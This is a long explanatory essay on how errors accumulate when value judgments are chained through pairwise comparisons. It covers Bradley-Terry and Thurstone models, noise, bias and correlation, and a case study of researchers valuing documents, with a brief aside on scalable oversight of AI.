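# How error compounds when value judgments are chained through local comparisons

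## Building a ranking from pairwise judgments

Pairwise comparison measures value by having a judge compare two items at a time and say which is better, or how many times better. A calculation then combines many such judgments into a ranking or a numerical scale. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses including chess ratings, wine tasting, school assessment and the development of large language models. *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors* (Mazurek, Kułakowski and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to the thirteenth century, and the first attempts to put numbers on the comparisons to the 1920s.

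Much of the method's appeal is that it can be useful even if no single answer is exact. But every answer has some error, which carries into the result. If a judge overrates A against B by a fifth, and B against C by a fifth, the combined scale overrates A against C by 44 percent. If the judge instead underrated B against C by a fifth, the two errors would nearly cancel.

### Why people judge value by comparing

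Value has no natural unit like the metre, so anyone who asks what a scientific paper is worth must first choose a unit. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, argues that "How much better is A than B?" is a more concrete question than "What is the value of A?" The psychologist Louis Thurstone made a related point in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), where he argued that comparison can yield a scale for any quality people perceive in degrees, even if no instrument can measure it.

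Decision theory has a formal version of the missing unit. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says that preferences obeying certain axioms determine this function only "up to positive affine transformation". Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, gives a function that represents the preferences equally well. Likewise, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since the ratio changes when the same temperatures are written as 68°F and 50°F. So "how many times more valuable?" makes sense only once the judge has chosen a zero, such as a world in which the item does not exist.

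In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing good efficiently, to value 15 research documents by comparing them with one another. Some were confused about what "value" referred to, and he planned to specify it in any repeat.

A second reason to compare is that human attention is limited. Jiang, Lim and colleagues, in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2008), cite an argument that most people can rank only five to nine alternatives at once. They add that most people find it easier to compare 20 films a pair at a time than to rank all 20. Comparing also avoids the arbitrariness of rating scales, on which two viewers who like a film equally may give it different numbers of stars. It also removes some of the error caused by a judge's mood. Thurstone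 observed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that a reader in a generous mood sees two handwriting samples as both a little better than usual, so the difference between them hardly changes.

Sometimes the whole is too large for a judge to take in, and the judge must work from only two items or one small step. A judgment made this way is a local comparison.

### Four projects on one scale

In an ordinal judgment, a person only picks the better of two items, while in a ratio judgment they estimate how many times more valuable one is than the other. In a second post, *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* (2022), Moss contrasts "Do you prefer to lose your arm or your leg?" with the question of how many times worse one loss would be. The ratio question is harder to answer, but a simple choice between the two losses doesn't show how much worse one is.

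Suppose a reviewer at a foundation is valuing four projects and judges that A is worth 2 times B, B is worth 3 times C, and C is worth 2 times D. These ratio judgments form a comparison graph, with a point for each project and a line for each compared pair. The three lines make a chain from A to D, and multiplying the ratios along it makes A worth 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 times D. If D is set to 1, then C = 2, B = 6 and A = 12.

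Three judgments were enough for four items because the graph is connected. If the reviewer had compared only A with B and C with D, there would have been no way to place one pair relative to the other. Comparing every pair would have taken six judgments, and the number grows quickly because n items have n(n−1)/2 pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with each pair put to a language model ten times, for 102,960 queries.

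The scale includes comparisons that the reviewer never made. It ranks A above C, which follows from the reviewer's judgments only if we assume transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It also scores A at exactly 6 times C, which requires the stronger assumption of multiplicative consistency, meaning that the ratio of A to C equals the ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C.

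Now the reviewer compares A with D directly and judges A to be worth 6 times D, whereas the chain gave 12. The four judgments form a loop, a chain that returns to its start, but the ratios around it do not multiply to 1. The judgments are still transitive, since they all fit the order A, B, C, D, but they are not multiplicatively consistent. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a currency market. A trader who exchanges one unit of A along the chain receives 12 units of D, buys A back at 6 units of D each, and ends with two units of A. This profit would be impossible if all the exchange rates came from a single set of prices.

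### Why logarithms are the natural scale

Ratios multiply along a chain, so their logarithms add. The natural logarithms of 2, 3 and 2 are 0.693, 1.099 and 0.693, which sum to 2.485, the logarithm of 12. If the judgments are consistent, the log ratios around a loop sum to zero. Here the direct judgment of 6 closes the loop and contributes −1.792, so the sum is 0.693, an inconsistency of a factor of two.

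Least squares is a standard way to reconcile the judgments. It finds the scale whose log ratios have the smallest sum of squared differences from the judged log ratios. With a single loop and four equally trusted judgments, the reviewer can do this by hand. Each judgment's log ratio shifts by a quarter of the discrepancy, or 0.173, which changes the ratio itself by a factor of 1.19.

| Pair | Judged ratio | Its logarithm | Adjusted logarithm | Adjusted ratio |
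|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 0.693 | 0.520 | 1.68 |
| B to C | 3 | 1.099 | 0.925 | 2.52 |
| C to D | 2 | 0.693 | 0.520 | 1.68 |
| A to D | 6 | 1.792 | 1.965 | 7.14 |

The new scale is D = 1, C = 1.68, B = 4.24, A = 7.14, and multiplying its ratios around the loop gives 1. Sempere instead multiplied the judgments along each route from an item to a reference item and took the geometric mean of the results, which here would put A at √(12 × 6), or 8.49. His rule weights the three-step route and the direct judgment equally, whereas least squares gives the direct judgment three times as much weight because each of the route's three judgments can add error.

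Using logarithms also gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates that miss by the same factor. Suppose A is worth 10 times as much as B, and one judge answers 20 while another answers 5. Both are off by a factor of two, but their errors are +10 and −5, and their average answer is 12.5. In natural logarithms the errors are +0.693 and −0.693, so averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the correct answer of 10.

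This is the reason to use a multiplicative error model, in which the judged ratio is the true ratio times an error factor that equals 1 for a perfect judgment. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, wrote judgments in this form, and Moss uses it too, because taking logarithms turns the problem into an ordinary linear regression. The log error of a comparison is the log of the judged ratio minus the log of the true ratio, and log errors add along a chain just as log ratios do.

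### Getting a scale out of "better" and "worse"

A single ordinal judgment shows which of two items someone values more, but not how many times more. Repeated judgments can supply that multiple. Thurstone noted that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and he used this inconsistency to measure how far apart items are. The closer two items are in value, the more often their order changes from one occasion to the next.

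The Bradley-Terry model is the most common way to use this. It gives each item i a positive worth w_i, and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j).

On the reviewer's first scale of 12, 6, 2 and 1, A beats B with probability 12/18 (67 percent), B beats C with probability 6/8 (75 percent), and A beats C with probability 12/14 (86 percent). The corresponding odds are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, so they multiply along the chain as ratio judgments should. Doubling every worth changes none of the probabilities, so the user has to choose a convention to set the overall scale. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), for example, makes the worths sum to 1.

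The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In Thurstone's version, each item's perceived value follows a bell curve. Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the two models usually fit data very similarly.

Thurstone's scheme measures worth in units of the judge's own fluctuations, so a large gap between two items means that judges tell them apart reliably. It does not necessarily mean that one is much more valuable. For example, nearly everyone offered £101 or £100 will take the £101, so the odds might be a thousand to one even though the ratio of the sums is 1.01.

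Perfect agreement also causes a problem, because if A wins every comparison with the other items, the best-fitting worth for A is infinite. The condition for finite estimates, given by Hamilton and colleagues, is that however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A scale built from ordinal judgments therefore depends on judges sometimes disagreeing, with one another or with themselves.

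### Noise, bias and preferences without a scale

Random noise could explain why the reviewer's loop failed to close by a factor of two. On another day, the same reviewer might have put A at 1.5 times B, or at 9 times D. The spread (σ), which is the standard deviation of the log error in one comparison, measures this noise. A spread of 0.5 means that a typical judgment is off by a factor of about 1.65, up or down. Noise raises judgments about as often as it lowers them, so averaging repeated judgments reduces it.

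Bias (b) is the part of the log error that stays the same from one comparison to the next. A reviewer who overstates every advantage by 10 percent has a bias of 0.095, the logarithm of 1.1, and repeating the question doesn't change it. Thurstone described one likely cause, contrast: seeing two items side by side exaggerates the difference between them. The opposite tendency, understating differences, would explain the reviewer's loop. Perhaps A really is worth 12 times D, and the reviewer avoids large numbers.

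Some biases distort judgments without making them inconsistent. The psychologist Stanley Stevens found that people perceive many physical magnitudes as a power of the true one, and Saaty quotes exponents from 0.3 for loudness to 4 for electric shock. If a reviewer with an exponent of one half compares projects A, B, C and D, truly worth 12, 6, 2 and 1, the chain judgments are 1.41, 1.73 and 1.41. The direct judgment of A against D is 3.46, which equals their product before rounding, even though every gap on a log scale is half its true size. Saaty expected the exponent to be 1 for judgments based on knowledge rather than the senses, but he had no measurement to support this.

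There may also be no true scale to recover. Suppose the reviewer cares about three criteria. One ranks the projects A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. This is the Condorcet paradox, best known from voting, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a single person who weighs several criteria can run into it as well. The cycle isn't a mistake, so more careful answers would only confirm it. Log error is also undefined here, because there is no true ratio to measure it against.

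One open loop isn't enough to tell which of these faults produced it. Asking the reviewer the same four questions on ten different days would show how much of the discrepancy is noise. It would not distinguish a bias from a preference that doesn't fit a scale, since both would be the same each day.

### Where people chain comparisons

Saaty introduced the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s for decisions with several criteria. The user arranges the problem in levels, with the goal at the top, the criteria beneath it and the options at the bottom, and makes ratio judgments within each level on a scale from 1 to 9. The method converts these judgments into weights and multiplies the weights down the levels. A ratio of 12, like that of A to D, is off the scale. For items this far apart, Saaty proposed sorting them into groups and using the largest item of one group as the smallest of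 the next, which forms a chain with one shared item at each link.

Pairwise comparisons can also be used more directly, to elicit a person's utilities. Sempere's participants were asked "how many times as valuable is this document as that one?", with one document fixed at a value of 1. His app chose the pairs by a sorting procedure that prevented participants from ranking the documents in a cycle, although the multiples they gave could still disagree. Researchers now ask AI systems similar questions. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew up 500 outcomes, including receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of these outcomes and fitted a Thurstone model to the choices.

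Scalable oversight covers methods for letting a weaker judge supervise work that is too hard to judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the difficulty as getting a reliable training signal when human supervision is scarce, or less capable than the system being supervised. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), some proposals break a hard evaluation into simpler subproblems that people can supervise and recombine. Iterated amplification, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it, combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard one. These are still research proposals, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. The foundation's reviewer could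 always compare A and D directly and discover that the chain had gone wrong, but an overseer who can follow each step of a long piece of AI work and cannot judge the whole has no such direct comparison.

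## How error grows along a single chain

The reviewer's chain from A to D had three steps. A longer chain has more places to go wrong, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose every judgment is off by a factor of two, and is as likely to be too high as too low. After nine judgments, the result could be off by a factor of 2⁹ = 512, but only if all nine errors go the same way, which happens in one chain in 256. In 82 percent of chains, the result is off by a factor of 8 or less.

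### Noise grows with the square root of the length

Let ε_i be the log error of the judgment at step i. Williams and Crawford (1980), in *Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, a report for the US Air Force, assumed log-normal error factors, which means that the log errors follow a bell curve. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption in the field. Since log errors add along a chain, n steps give

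judged ratio = true ratio × exp(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ).

Scientists often combine percentage errors by adding their squares and taking the square root, but this is an approximation that holds only for small errors. The calculation is exact when done with logarithms, according to the international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008).

The variances of independent errors add. If each step has spread σ, the chain's log error has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n, so a typical error is a factor of

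exp(σ√n).

The examples below use σ = 0.9, close to what Moss estimated for most of the researchers in Sempere's exercise. A single judgment is then typically off by a factor of 2.5, and a nine-step chain by a factor of exp(2.7), or about 15. "Typically" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of nine-step chains are off by more than a factor of 15. A range that covers 95 percent of them extends a factor of 200 in either direction. A steadier judge would make smaller errors. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) recommends 0.6 as a working value for the spread of AHP judgments, which gives a typical nine-step error of a factor of 6.

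When some steps are noisier than others, the chain's variance is still the sum of the steps' variances, so one bad step can dominate. A step with a spread of 2 adds about as much variance as five steps with a spread of 0.9. *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* (2026), a paper on putting different measurements of the depth people see in pictures on one scale, points out that a long chain of weak links can connect two items and still leave the comparison between them nearly useless.

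A chain also makes inefficient use of a fixed number of judgments. Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024), in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, calculated the precision of six designs with the same total number of comparisons, for between 4 and 512 items. The chain was the least precise, and its errors grew fastest as the number of items increased. Designs with several routes between items, or with short routes, did better.

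Error grows in a similar way with ordinal judgments. Suppose a judge makes L comparisons of each neighbouring pair in a chain of n items, and a Bradley-Terry model is used to estimate the items' worths from the wins and losses. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) proves that, if the range of worths stays the same, the largest error in any item's log worth grows at least in proportion to √(n/L). A chain four times as long therefore needs about four times as many judgments per link, or 16 times as many in total, to keep that error the same.

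### Bias grows in proportion to the length

If every log error contains the same bias b, the biases add up to nb and multiply the result by exp(nb). Take b = 0.1, which overstates every ratio by about 10 percent. After nine steps the bias has inflated the result by a factor of 2.5, which is small next to the factor of 15 from noise. But bias grows with n and noise only with √n, so bias eventually catches up. They are equal when nb = σ√n, or

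n = (σ/b)².

With σ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this happens at 81 steps, where each amounts to a factor of about 3,300.

Repeating the questions makes bias matter sooner. If the reviewer answers each question nine times and averages the logarithms, the spread per step falls from 0.9 to 0.3, assuming the repeats are independent. The bias stays at 0.1 per step, so the accumulated bias now matches the accumulated noise after nine steps.

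Some consistent faults in a judge do not add up in this way. A reviewer who favours whichever item comes first on the page has a constant bias if the items always appear in chain order, but shuffling the order turns most of that bias into noise. If a judge compresses every ratio by the same power, the number of steps does not affect the overall distortion. With an exponent of one half, like that of the reviewer in the earlier example, the chain gives the square root of the true ratio between its ends, however many steps it has.

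Surveyors have run chains of local comparisons across whole continents. In levelling, a crew reads the height difference between two rods, moves on a hundred metres or so and reads the next. Height differences can be added directly, without logarithms. The US Geological Survey's *Leveling Error Analysis* gives the random error of high-grade surveys made in 1994 as 0.69 to 1.29 millimetres times the square root of the distance in kilometres. Over the roughly 4,500 km between the east and west coasts of the United States, the random error is 9 cm at most.

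Yet the national height system that surveyors completed in 1991 was off by about a metre from coast to coast, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2020). Much of its data was older and less accurate, but random error would have to be more than ten times the 1994 figure to explain a metre, even along a single chain. A constant error of 0.22 mm per kilometre would be enough. It is smaller than a random error of 1.29 mm over one kilometre, but would become the larger of the two after 34 km. USGS names miscalibrated rods and the bending of light in the air as the main sources of systematic error in levelling. BNP Media's *The 2022 IGS Datum Modernization of the NSRS* lists the levelling errors that accumulate across the country among the reasons for replacing the system. NOAA, the US agency responsible, says users of the replacement will compute heights from satellite data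 and a model of gravity, without a chain of levels.

### Errors that steps share

Between independent noise and constant bias lies correlation, where errors at different steps tend to go the same way. Suppose the correlation between any two steps' errors is c. The variance of the sum then contains n terms of σ², one for each step, and n(n−1) terms of cσ², one for each ordered pair of different steps. Together they make

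nσ²(1 + (n−1)c).

With c = 0, the variance is nσ², as for independent errors. With c = 1, it is n²σ², so the spread grows in proportion to n, as a bias does. Even a weak correlation matters in a long chain, because the number of pairs of errors grows much faster than the number of steps. With c = 0.1, the variance of a nine-step chain is 1.8 times as large as with independent errors, and the typical error rises from a factor of 15 to 37.

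| Steps | Independent noise, σ = 0.9 | The same noise with correlation 0.1 | Bias alone, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 37 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 90 | 4,000 | 12 |
| 81 | 3,300 | 36 billion | 3,300 |

Each entry is the factor by which the chained ratio is typically off. The correlated column grows so fast because a positive correlation acts as a hidden bias. Each log error is the sum of a part shared by every step in the chain, with variance cσ², and a part specific to that step, with variance (1−c)σ². The shared part varies between judges or days, and nobody knows its sign in advance. Here its standard deviation is 0.28 per step, nearly three times the bias of 0.1.

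JCGM uses ten 1,000-ohm resistors in series to show the danger of ignoring correlation. A technician has calibrated all of them against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. If that standard is off, all ten resistors are off by the same amount, so the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors would wrongly give 0.32 ohms.

A single reviewer who judges every step is a shared standard of this kind. JCGM advises measuring the correlation by varying whatever the measurements share, or treating the shared influence as a separate quantity with its own uncertainty. The foundation could follow this advice by giving the same chain to several reviewers and checking whether some give high values at every step.

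Correlation between errors can also make a chain more accurate. Moss suggests a model in which part of the error belongs to each item, not to the comparison. If the reviewer overrates B by the same factor whenever it appears, the ratio of A to B will be too low and the ratio of B to C too high by that factor, so the error cancels when the two are multiplied. If all errors were of this kind, only misjudgments of the two end items would remain, and a chain of any length would be as accurate as a direct comparison. The square-root law therefore applies to errors that arise independently in each comparison.

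### Order is more reliable than ratio

Suppose each item in a chain is truly worth twice the next. The log gap between neighbours is 0.693 and the spread of a judgment is 0.9, so the reviewer puts a neighbouring pair in the wrong order about 22 percent of the time. Over nine steps, the log gap between the ends grows ninefold to 6.24, but the spread only triples to 2.7, so the ends come out in the wrong order only about 1 percent of the time.

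In general, if g is the true log gap at each step, the chance of the wrong order is

Φ(−g√n / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. What matters is the size of the gap relative to its spread, and here the gap grows faster.

The ratio has meanwhile become far less certain. The first item is worth 512 times the last, but only about two-thirds of nine-step chains would give an estimate between 34 and 7,600. A reviewer could be nearly sure that the first item is better and still not know whether it is better by a factor of tens or thousands. Chains also put all nine neighbouring pairs in the right order only 11 percent of the time.

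These odds assume that each item in the chain is worth less than the one before. If the values rise and fall along the chain and the first item is worth only twice the last, the gap between the ends is still 0.693 but the spread is 2.7. The chance of the wrong order is then 40 percent, compared with 22 percent for a direct comparison. Correlated errors also weaken the result. With c = 0.1 and every step a factor of two, the chance of the wrong order after nine steps is about 4 percent, and a longer chain never brings it below 0.7 percent.

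A bias b against the true direction reduces the effective gap at each step to g − b, which can remove the advantage altogether. If each step is a factor of two, a bias of 0.1 only raises the risk of getting the ends in the wrong order after nine steps from 1 percent to 2.4 percent. But if each item is only 5 percent better than the next, the log gap is 0.049, which is smaller than the bias, so a longer chain is more likely to get its ends in the wrong order. The risk is 57 percent after nine steps, 72 percent after 100 and 96 percent after 1,000. Such a bias can arise if, for example, steps enter the chain because they look good.

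### Why the average chained estimate is too high

The two judges who answered 20 and 5 when the true ratio was 10 averaged 12.5, or 1.25 times the truth. If the errors in a chain are independent, these averages multiply from step to step. A chain of nine steps, each equally likely to come out at double or half its true ratio, therefore averages 1.25⁹, or about 7.5, times the truth, even though overestimates and underestimates are equally common.

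For log-normal errors, the mean of a chained ratio exceeds the true ratio by a factor of

exp(nσ²/2).

With σ = 0.9, the mean estimate is 1.5 times the true ratio after one step and 38 times after nine. In the chain of doublings, where the true ratio is 512, the mean is about 19,600. The mean is a poor guide to what a reviewer would usually get, since 91 percent of chains come out below it. A few enormous overestimates pull it up, and underestimates can't fall below zero to offset them.

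The mean also gives a conflicting result if the reviewer runs the chain backwards. The true ratio of the last item to the first is 1/512, and noise inflates the mean of that ratio 38-fold too, to about 1/13. The reviewer would therefore estimate that the first item is worth 19,600 times the last by averaging forwards, but only about 13 times by averaging backwards.

Medians and geometric means avoid both problems. If there is no bias, the median chained ratio is the true one, because half the errors fall on each side, and inverting the ratios inverts the median. The same is true of the geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms. Williams and Crawford chose geometric means partly because reversing every judgment should only invert the scale. Saaty's original calculation, which uses weighted arithmetic averages, does not meet this requirement. In Williams and Crawford's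 simulations, the two methods performed almost equally well when judgments were nearly consistent, but with noisier judgments the geometric mean came closer to the true scale than Saaty's method did.

A funder who cares about expected value may still need a mean, because even a small chance that one project is worth 10,000 times another could affect the decision. But the funder should calculate that mean from their uncertainty about the true ratio, including what they knew before the comparisons. Averaging the noisy answers instead would favor the projects with the longest chains.

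### Where the formulas fail

The percentages above assume a bell curve, but real judgments can have heavier tails, which make very large errors more common. In Moss's analysis, one researcher's 36 answers had a spread of 2.22, which fell to 0.87 when Moss dropped four of them. With a spread of 2.22, a nine-step chain is typically off by a factor of 780, and with 0.87 by a factor of 14. Neither number describes this researcher well. If one answer in nine is an outlier, about a third of nine-step chains contain none and do fairly well, while the rest may be off by far more. Moss recommends robust regression, which gives outliers less weight. It can't help with a single chain, because a scale can always be made to fit every answer in the chain exactly, so no answer stands out as an outlier.

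With heavy-tailed errors, the variance is still nσ² as long as σ is finite. Independent errors from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with infinite variance, don't cancel at all, and their typical sum grows in proportion to n. If the chance of a large log error falls off only as a power of its size, the expected value of the ratio is infinite after just one step, even if σ is finite.

Zero and negative values cause a different problem because they have no logarithm. A harmful project isn't worth any positive multiple of a beneficial one, and no finite multiple of a worthless project equals a useful one. Values near zero are also hard to use. If a project has benefits of 10 and costs of 9, overestimating the benefits by 10 percent doubles its estimated net value, which adds a large error to any chain that passes through it. One remedy is to ask for differences instead of ratios. Singh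 and colleagues do this for basketball, where each comparison is the points margin in a game and a team's rating can be negative. Errors still add along the chain and follow the square-root law, but they are measured in points instead of as a factor. Using differences for value judgments requires a unit that the judge can use at every step.

Bounded answer scales turn noise into bias. On Saaty's scale from 1 to 9, a reviewer who judges A to be 5 times B and B to be 4 times C cannot give the consistent answer of 20 for A against C. Garinei, Piccioni and colleagues (2021), in *R&D Evaluation Methodology Based on Group-AHP with Uncertainty*, call this a major drawback because it can make consistency impossible. The limit also distorts judgments of ratios that do fit on the scale. Suppose the true ratio is 8 and the reviewer's log errors have a spread of 0.9. About 45 percent of answers would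 exceed 9, and the scale would cap them at 9 while leaving nearly all the underestimates unchanged. An otherwise unbiased reviewer would then have an average log error of −0.30. A chain of nine such steps would understate the ratio between its ends by a factor of about 15. This is about as large as the typical error from noise on an unbounded scale, but it is always in the same direction.

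## Chained value judgments made by people

To measure these errors in people, a researcher needs judgments of the same ratio reached by more than one route. Sempere collected some from six researchers for *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* while trying to create a unit of research value. He expected their answers to be consistent enough to serve as a best guess at the truth, so that forecasters could then predict how valuable the group would find a new project. The answers were so inconsistent that he decided to improve the methods of eliciting and combining judgments first.

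### Six researchers and fifteen documents

The documents ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. Each researcher spent one to two hours comparing them. The app chose the pairs by merge sort, which divides a list into small pieces, orders each piece and then merges them by repeatedly comparing their first remaining items. Merge sort has to compare every two documents that end up adjacent in the final order, because no other comparisons could settle which comes first. The answers therefore include a complete chain of 14 links from the best document to the worst. Each remaining answer closes a loop by comparing two documents that the chain already connects. Gavin Leech, for example, gave 36 answers, 22 more than the 14 needed to connect 15 documents.

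In one badly inconsistent loop, Misha Yagudin judged document M to be worth 2 times L, L 100 times K, and K 2 times J, so M should be worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times J. When he compared M with J directly, he answered 33. In one of Leech's loops, one chain of comparisons made one document worth 10,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000 times another, while another calculation from his answers gave 10. Sempere still described Leech as generally consistent, and explained that Leech had been paying particular attention to this.

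The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the documents, but not on how much more valuable one was than another. For Fin Moorhouse, the best document was worth about 130,000 times as much as the worst, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For Leech, it was worth about 4 trillion times as much, a range of 12.6 orders of magnitude. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.5 for each of the 14 links.

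Leech defended his wide range in the comments on Sempere's post. He thought the book *Superintelligence* had 100,000 times as many readers as a stub article on a wiki, concerned an issue more than 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points. Multiplying these gives a difference of 11 orders of magnitude. This argument is also a chain, so any errors in its three factors multiply.

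### How much of the inconsistency was noise

Moss used linear regression to fit a scale to each researcher's log ratios, and estimated the spread from how far the answers fell from that scale. For five of the researchers, the spread was between 0.86 and 1.04, so a single answer was typically off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Removing four outliers reduced Leech's spread from 2.22 to 0.87. These figures show how far each researcher's answers differed from their own best-fitting scale, which could itself be wrong.

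Noise alone could plausibly explain the inconsistency in Yagudin's loop. The log discrepancy is ln 400 − ln 33 = 5.99 − 3.50 = 2.49. The loop contains four judgments, and his spread was 0.87, so noise alone gives the discrepancy a standard deviation of 0.87 × √4 = 1.74. The observed discrepancy is about 1.4 standard deviations, and noise would produce one at least as large in about 15 percent of such loops. Sempere also chose this loop to illustrate inconsistency, so it is probably more inconsistent than most.

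Leech's loop is harder to dismiss as noise. If we treat the 10 as a single direct answer, the discrepancy is ln 5,000, or 8.5. With a spread of 0.87, that is 4.9 standard deviations, which noise would produce about once in a million loops. With his full spread of 2.22, it is only 1.9 standard deviations, but this reasoning is circular because wild answers made his spread so large. A slip, or a change in what he was judging, seems more likely than ordinary noise. All four of the outliers that Moss removed are among the last six answers in Leech's data, so he may have been getting tired.

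Leech's range also depends heavily on how it is calculated. Sempere averaged over routes and got 12.6 orders of magnitude, whereas Moss used a regression and got about 9 between Leech's best and worst documents, so the two results differ by a factor of thousands.

Moss measured agreement between the researchers with a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement. He found 0.70, which impressed him. For pairs, it ranged from 0.91 (Leech and Yagudin) to 0.40 (Leech and Moorhouse). Moorhouse, who had the narrowest range of values, agreed least with the others. The coefficient falls if two people use scales of different widths, even if they rank everything in the same order. Loops cannot reveal this kind of difference, just as they could not for the reviewer whose exponent was one half.

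Even after combining all of Leech's answers, Moss could say little about how much Leech valued Shannon's paper. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 135 to 150,000 times the value of a paper on Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to fail once people aim at them. That is a factor of about 33 either side of the interval's geometric midpoint. If the interval shrank in proportion to Leech's spread, removing the four outliers would reduce this factor to about 4.

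Pooling all six researchers gave an interval from 44 to 10,740, which is still a factor of 16 either way. Moss's pooled model has two sources of error, the noise in each person's answers and the differences between people's underlying views. Asking the same six people more questions would reduce only the noise. Moss suspected that only some of them had considered how soon someone else would have invented information theory, which would mean they were answering different questions.

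### Relative value functions

In Moss's chart of Leech's values, the intervals are all about equally wide on a log scale, except that the Goodhart paper has none. It has no interval because it is the unit, not because Leech was certain of its value. If Shannon's paper were the unit, Shannon's paper would have no interval instead. Uncertainty on a scale like this is about how the values of two items compare, so a list with one range per item can misrepresent it.

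A relative value function is a computer function that stores the uncertainty for each pair of items. It takes any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. Suppose project A supplies bed nets to two villages, and project B supplies the same nets to one similar village. The foundation's reviewer is confident that A is worth about twice as much as B, with a spread of only 0.1. But the reviewer has little idea how either project compares with a research paper, and gives that comparison a spread of 2, or a factor of 7.4.

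A list of values measured in research papers would show A and B each with a spread of about 2. A reader who assumed that the two uncertainties were independent would calculate a spread of 2.8 for the ratio of A to B, and conclude that B had a 40 percent chance of being the better project. The real chance is negligible, because an error in the conversion from bed nets to papers raises or lowers both projects together. In general,

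Var(log A/B) = Var(log A) + Var(log B) − 2 Cov(log A, log B),

and a list with separate ranges leaves out the last term, the covariance.

To keep the covariance, the function runs many simulated cases, and in each one it draws a single value for the uncertain conversion and uses it for both projects. The reviewer only has to estimate a few relationships, from which the program can calculate the rest. If two groups of projects are joined only by a single, very uncertain comparison, the function will return wide distributions for ratios between the groups but leave those within each group narrow.

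The approach has weaknesses. The reviewer has to judge which uncertainties the items share. A single distribution for the ratio also works badly when an item's value could be zero or negative, so the function then has to return the two values jointly. Each simulated case assigns one value to each item, so its ratios always multiply to 1 around a loop. The reviewer therefore can't detect a mistaken input by finding inconsistent ratios, as they might if they judged every pair separately.

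Sempere later changed his app to accept ranges such as "1 to 10" instead of single numbers. Moss was not convinced that asking for distributions is worth the trouble, since inconsistencies between a person's answers already give an estimate of their uncertainty. But this estimate covers only noise, and a researcher who is unsure whether anyone used a document could still give consistent answers, because the same doubt affects every comparison involving it.

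### Should people try to be consistent?

Moss advises against trying to keep people's answers consistent. To be consistent, people have to remember their earlier answers and work out the later ones from them, which makes the result depend on the order of the questions. Moss prefers each answer to be a fresh measurement, as in psychological testing. He sees no statistical reason to prevent cycles, and would even repeat questions after some time has passed.

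Calculating an answer from earlier ones, instead of judging afresh, can make a reviewer's answers more consistent but the resulting scale less accurate. For example, a reviewer compares A with B and B with C, each with a spread of 0.9. If the reviewer multiplies these answers to get the ratio of A to C, the three ratios are perfectly consistent, but the ratio of A to C is typically off by a factor of 3.6. If the reviewer instead judges A against C afresh, the three ratios probably won't be consistent, but the best combination of the fresh judgment with the chain is typically off by only a factor of 2.1.

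Sempere proposed that participants make initial estimates, revise them to be more self-consistent, and only then discuss them with one another. Leech suggested discussing the largest disagreements, which he thought usually come from a fact that some people have missed, such as how few buyers of a popular book read it. Linch Zhang, another participant, wrote that he had very little intuition for the impact of research unless he had thought about it deeply.

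These are good reasons to let people reflect. Collecting more quick answers averages out noise, but it won't show a researcher that nobody had read the book. But people who reflect may resolve an inconsistency just by making the numbers agree, changing whichever answer is easiest to change. A foundation could get most of the benefits of both independent and revised answers by recording the independent ones first. It would have to estimate the spread from those initial answers, because people who have deliberately made their answers consistent will look less noisy than they are.

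### When each answer sets the next question

In Sempere's app, an odd answer could change which pairs of documents came up later, but the documents themselves stayed the same. Economists also use chains in which each answer becomes part of the next question. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced one such chain, the trade-off method, which is meant to measure a person's utility function without relying on probabilities, which people often misjudge.

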